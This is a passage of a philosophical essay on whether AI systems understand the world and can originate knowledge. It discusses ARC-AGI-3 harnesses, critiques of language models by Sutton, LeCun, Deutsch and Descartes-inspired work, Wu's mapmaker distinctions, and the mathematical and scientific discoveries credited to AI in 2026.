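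Whether a harness contains people's knowledge of the games matters most for judging understanding. Before ARC-AGI-3 was released, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried these on others. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with one of the harnesses, but in another it scored 0% with or without it. Much of the credit for the 97.1% belongs to the people who found a strategy that suited that game. The Provider Adapter gives the model a better memory but no strategy. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also do badly, however well she could reason. In terms of Chen and colleagues' levels of system, the claim that Astra understands these games is strongest for the model together with its memory. The model alone scores lower, at 62.7%, but still far higher than any system that existed in March.

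Some of the ability may have been present before Astra. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with another harness, compared with its official score of 30.16%. This is a claim by the harness's developers about their own product, and it is good evidence only if they tested the model on games that hadn't influenced the harness. If the result holds up, a low score on a minimal harness is weak evidence that a model can't understand something.

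ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. Unlike much of the real world, the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no chance events.

### Predicting what will happen

Two critics think language models lack contact with the physical world. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that these models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, has long argued that text contains too little information about the world. A September 2026 article in Alliancy quotes him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

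ARC-AGI-3 is a fair test of Sutton's claim, at least for a small artificial world. To win efficiently, a system has to predict what a key will do in a game that nobody has described to it. Astra can do this, so the claim isn't true of every system built on a language model. But Sutton could reply that reasoning models learn from rewards as well as from text, which is closer to the learning from experience that he recommends. Astra's success doesn't show how much each kind of training contributed. Astra's weights also don't change while it plays, so what it learns lasts only as long as its notes and stored reasoning.

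The games are a poor test of LeCun's claim because their designers kept perception simple to make reasoning the hard part. Models that generate video seem more relevant because they learn from recordings of physical events. Zhu distinguishes models that learn regularities by watching from models that predict how an environment responds to an action. A video model of the first kind might convincingly continue a film of a falling cup but be unable to predict what would happen if someone caught it.

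A model that makes convincing video may not even have learned a general law of motion. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video models on simulated objects that moved and collided according to simple laws. The models predicted new scenes almost perfectly when speeds and sizes were within the range they had seen. Outside that range they failed, tending to imitate the most similar training example instead of applying the law. They matched examples by colour more than by speed, although colour has no effect on how objects move. This is closer to LOOK-UP than to EQUATION. The models were small, and commercial video models have improved since 2024, but more realistic video doesn't prove that a model has learned the law. Researchers have to test it on speeds, sizes and combinations that its training left out.

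Robots face a harder test, because a wrong prediction can make them drop a cup. Many now run on a *vision-language-action* policy, a network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and produces movements. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that its policy π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it still made mistakes. The policy did better the more homes it had trained in, and with about 100 it did nearly as well as a version that had trained in the test home itself. The company ran this evaluation itself, and household chores demand much less than human-level intelligence.

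Even so, the result suggests that LeCun is partly right. Physical Intelligence found that images and text from the web helped the robot recognise unfamiliar kinds of objects, but the policy also needed recordings of robots handling things. Text may therefore contribute to understanding the physical world, even if it isn't enough alone. Premise 5 is also harder to apply to a robot like this than to a text-only model, because the robot has direct contact with the things it handles.

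## Whether AI systems can originate knowledge

When a model answers a question that people have already answered, it may only be repeating their answer. In 2026, AI systems answered some questions that nobody had known the answer to. These cases concern original knowledge, not original meaning.

Doubts that machines can originate knowledge are older than electronic computers. In her notes on the Analytical Engine, Babbage's planned computer, Ada Lovelace wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She thought it could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate mathematical truths (notes reproduced by the website Classics in the History of Psychology).

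Lovelace accepted that the engine would produce new results. People would need to know which operations to perform, but not the answer, and she thought much of the engine's value might lie in calculations too long to do by hand. One of her examples was the Moon's orbit. Astronomers had calculated about 295 numbers that describe how the orbit is disturbed, but their calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of them. For 14, they disagreed on whether the number was positive or negative. Lovelace expected the engine to eliminate such calculation errors.

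A discovery can involve a new result, method, concept or question, and these can come from different sources. If the engine had found the right value for one of the disputed numbers, the result would have been new, but people would have supplied the method, the concepts and the question.

### Turing's replies

One of Turing's (1950) answers to Lovelace is that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any other digital computer. Lovelace had no evidence that any digital computer could originate something, but if one can, the engine could have done so too with a suitable program.

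Turing also considers the complaint that machines never do anything really new. He asks who can be certain that their own original work didn't grow out of what they were taught, or result from following well-known principles. If human work can have sources and still be original, a language model's dependence on human text doesn't rule out originality. But a pupil who copies an essay also has sources, so this dependence doesn't show that the model originates anything.

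Turing's best-known reply is that machines often take him by surprise, mostly because he doesn't calculate carefully enough what they will do. But surprise is weak evidence of originality. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing describes a small program that took a sixteen-digit number and returned another number. He defied anyone to study its outputs and predict what it would return for new numbers, but few people would say that the program had discovered anything.

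Turing argues that people think machines can't surprise them because they assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. If that were true, working out consequences would be worthless. But it is clearly wrong in mathematics, where the theorems of geometry follow from a few axioms and people took centuries to find many of them. So a machine that only worked out the consequences of what people had told it could still make discoveries.

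### Creating explanations

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, sets a higher standard by reserving the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge. Following Popper, he holds that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Updating the probabilities of existing guesses isn't enough, because someone has to come up with the guesses. He thinks even imitation requires guessing. To learn how to make a fire by watching someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling, you have to guess what each action is for.

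Deutsch contrasts thinkers with chess programs, which have improved by searching more and more narrowly for moves that lead to a fixed goal. A person can decide halfway through a game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or invent a new game. Deutsch says a thinker's objectives are ideas like any others, which it creates and improves during the search. He concludes that developers won't produce a thinking program by defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it.

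Deutsch holds that any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other, so a computer with enough speed and memory could think whatever a brain can. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he also rejects the suggestion that quantum computation explains what is special about the human brain.

Deutsch's conclusion about training is less convincing. Like training, natural selection has a fixed criterion, yet it produced people who choose their own objectives. On Deutsch's own account, it favoured creative brains because they could preserve cultural knowledge, not because they innovated, and for hundreds of thousands of years people invented almost nothing. So a process with a fixed criterion can produce a system that isn't confined to that criterion. Deutsch could reply that developers also train models to avoid many ideas, which natural selection didn't do to people,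 but that objection would apply only to particular ways of training.

### Speaking without a prompt

*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled*, a paper under peer review, bases a different argument on Descartes. It distinguishes *productivity*, the capacity to combine elements into new structures, from *creativity*, the use of that capacity in ways that suit the situation without being controlled by any identifiable stimulus. Descartes thought a machine might utter words when something acted on its organs, but couldn't arrange them in varied ways to answer whatever people said to it.

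Noam Chomsky used a similar idea in 1959 against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as a response to stimuli. Someone looking out at the rain might say that the washing is getting wet, that she misses Lisbon or that the roof needs mending. We can identify which feature of the scene was the "stimulus" only after she has spoken, so it doesn't help us predict what she will say.

According to *Incited and Inclined*, language models lack this freedom because they produce nothing until they receive an input, and then they always produce something. The paper extends this to agents, tracing their actions back to people's instructions even when much time has passed. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is an apparent exception. Within days the agents had written more than 120,000 posts, some about a new religion called Crustafarianism, but people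 had to register the agents and tell them what to post about, and a "heartbeat" function prompted them at intervals to take part.

The argument confuses what starts a model with what determines its output. A prompt explains why a model writes something at a particular moment, but nobody could find a new proof just by reading the prompt that led to it. An exam question also prompts a student to answer, and we don't conclude that her answer is uncreative. Unlike the model, she also speaks unprompted and can refuse to sit the exam. Engineers could make a model start work without a request by giving it a timer and a list of unfinished projects. The paper would count the timer as an input, but by that standard hunger and memories might count as inputs to a person. The paper answers that no known cause explains what people say, perhaps because nothing causes it or because the causes are too complicated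 to trace. It accepts that science might one day find an explanation.

The outcome of that dispute has little bearing on who can discover things. The paper itself says that its verdict on a model that produced a correct proof would stand even if the model *knew* the proof was correct. A mathematician who worked only on problems her employer gave her, and only when asked, could still prove new theorems.

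### Map users and mapmakers

Language models get much of what they know from people, which leaves open how much credit they deserve for what they do with it. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) compares relying on this knowledge to using a map that someone else made. Wu grants that a system's internal representations are about things and that the system reasons with them, and asks what other abilities this implies.

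Suppose two systems have the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. The procedure checks every place one step from the start, then every place two steps away, and so on. It therefore finds a shortest route whenever a route exists. Since we know why the procedure works, we can conclude that both systems can find routes nobody has tested them on, including some the mapmaker never considered.

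Both systems then receive reports on a different network of passages between six places. The reports list which of the fifteen possible direct connections exist. One system draws a new map from the reports, while the other keeps its old map. Before the reports arrived, both would have given the same answer to every question about the old network. Even perfect performance with a map therefore doesn't show that a system can make one.

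Wu also distinguishes between learning a rule from a description and finding it in examples. For example, devices might each have or lack a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, and one of six possible rules determines which devices belong to a category. The rules include "(trigger or gate) and charge" and "at least two of trigger, gate and charge". A learner can find the right rule by eliminating those that don't fit the examples. If a device with everything except a trigger belongs to the category, only the two quoted rules remain. The learner can decide between them by finding out whether a device with only a trigger and a gate belongs, because it does under "at least two" but not under the other rule.

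Another system might learn any of the six rules from a description and immediately apply it perfectly, but be unable to discover the rule from examples. Even a system that can learn from examples may be bad at choosing them. If it keeps asking about a device with none of the four features, it will learn nothing, because all six rules exclude that device. The system may also lose what it has learned when someone clears its memory.

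Wu applies these distinctions to particular experiments. He credits the Othello network's record of the board with helping to predict moves. Training produced that record, but this doesn't show that the finished network could work out the rules of another game. Solving ARC puzzles is better evidence of learning from examples because the solver isn't given the rule. If a model solves them with software that tests many candidate programs, Wu credits the model and the software together. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence of a further ability because a player in those games has to choose what to try.

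Wu's proofs use imaginary systems designed for the purpose, and they show only that a system can have some of these abilities without the others. Wu accepts that a real system's successes may be good evidence of abilities that nobody has tested directly. The argument also applies to people. Most people who understand that matter consists of atoms learned it from others and couldn't have discovered it. The distinctions still help in assessing claims that a system has discovered something, because a system can find something new within a framework it could never have developed itself.

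### Discoveries and disputed discoveries in 2026

The clearest cases of new results are in mathematics. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points, one unit apart, has 180 such pairs. Other arrangements have more, but Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows more slowly than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for every positive $\varepsilon$. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this. *Incited and Inclined* accepts that the result is new and correct, but denies that it shows creativity in Descartes's sense.

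In March the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Willison (2026) quotes him celebrating a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving". Knuth also said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI.

Such successes don't show how often a system fails. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open Erdős problems (about 3%) within a fixed budget, and reportedly 5 (about 7%) over all attempts. A problem described as "open" may also already have a solution in a paper that few people have read.

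On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to TNW, OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Even a successful check in Lean shows only that the formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms. People still have to confirm that this statement matches the claim in the manuscript and that nobody has proved it before. They have had very little time to do this, so the number of new and correct results is still uncertain.

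It can also be unclear who made a discovery. In September Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover an enzyme system, but *The New York Times* reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, a post on the blog onepercentrule, describes Deutsch's general point that we can't tell from a program's output how much of the knowledge was in its input and how much the program created. An experiment might confirm what the enzymes do, but it wouldn't show where the knowledge came from. Someone would have to compare what the group told Claude with what Claude added.

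These cases provide less evidence of new methods than of new results. A proof can be new even if every technique in it is familiar, and Lean doesn't check whether a technique is new. A method can also be new to a system without being new to anyone else, like the one the modular addition network learned during training. The best evidence of an important new method would be mathematicians using it to solve other problems, which takes time.

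Open-ended research also requires judgement about what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on unpublished research questions in two case studies. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original researchers, who knew the questions best, rejected both results. A further test with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went similarly. Two cases are too few to support a general conclusion, and the judges may have preferred their own approaches, but in these cases engineering skill was not enough to produce research they would accept.

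New *concepts* are harder still. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes an "Einstein test", which asks whether a model could rediscover relativity from only the evidence that Einstein had. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, reports that today's models would probably fail. The learner in Wu's example chooses among existing rules, but Einstein had to change what it meant for two events to happen at the same time. None of the 2026 cases clearly involves such a conceptual change. Few people would pass the test either, so failing it shows a lack of exceptional originality, not of understanding. The test would also be hard to run, because current models have read about relativity and developers would have to train a new one on older texts.

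In the best-documented cases, people also chose the question. Erdős posed the conjecture that the OpenAI model disproved, and Knuth had already been working on his problem before Claude solved it. Deutsch thinks it matters a great deal who chooses the question. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, not turning them into actions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch said this would convince him that the model had general intelligence.

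Models already choose many smaller questions, such as which intermediate claims are worth trying to prove on the way to a theorem. Turing asked whether a machine could do something more ambitious and develop a whole theory from one idea, as a few minds can. He compared most minds to a pile of nuclear fuel too small to sustain a chain reaction, because each idea they receive leads on average to less than one further idea. The 722 manuscripts would be a striking example of a machine sustaining such a chain if each result had suggested the next problem, but not if people had supplied the problems one by one.

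None of these discoveries settles whether the systems' meaning is borrowed. Mathematical proofs are particularly poor evidence because a computer can check them by the form of their symbols alone. An experiment can show that a claim about an enzyme is false, but it could do so even if the claim's meaning were borrowed.

The discoveries make it harder to say that all of the systems' knowledge is borrowed. As far as anyone knows, no person had already thought of the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, as people had with the puns in Block's lookup table. People may still have given the words in the disproof their meaning.
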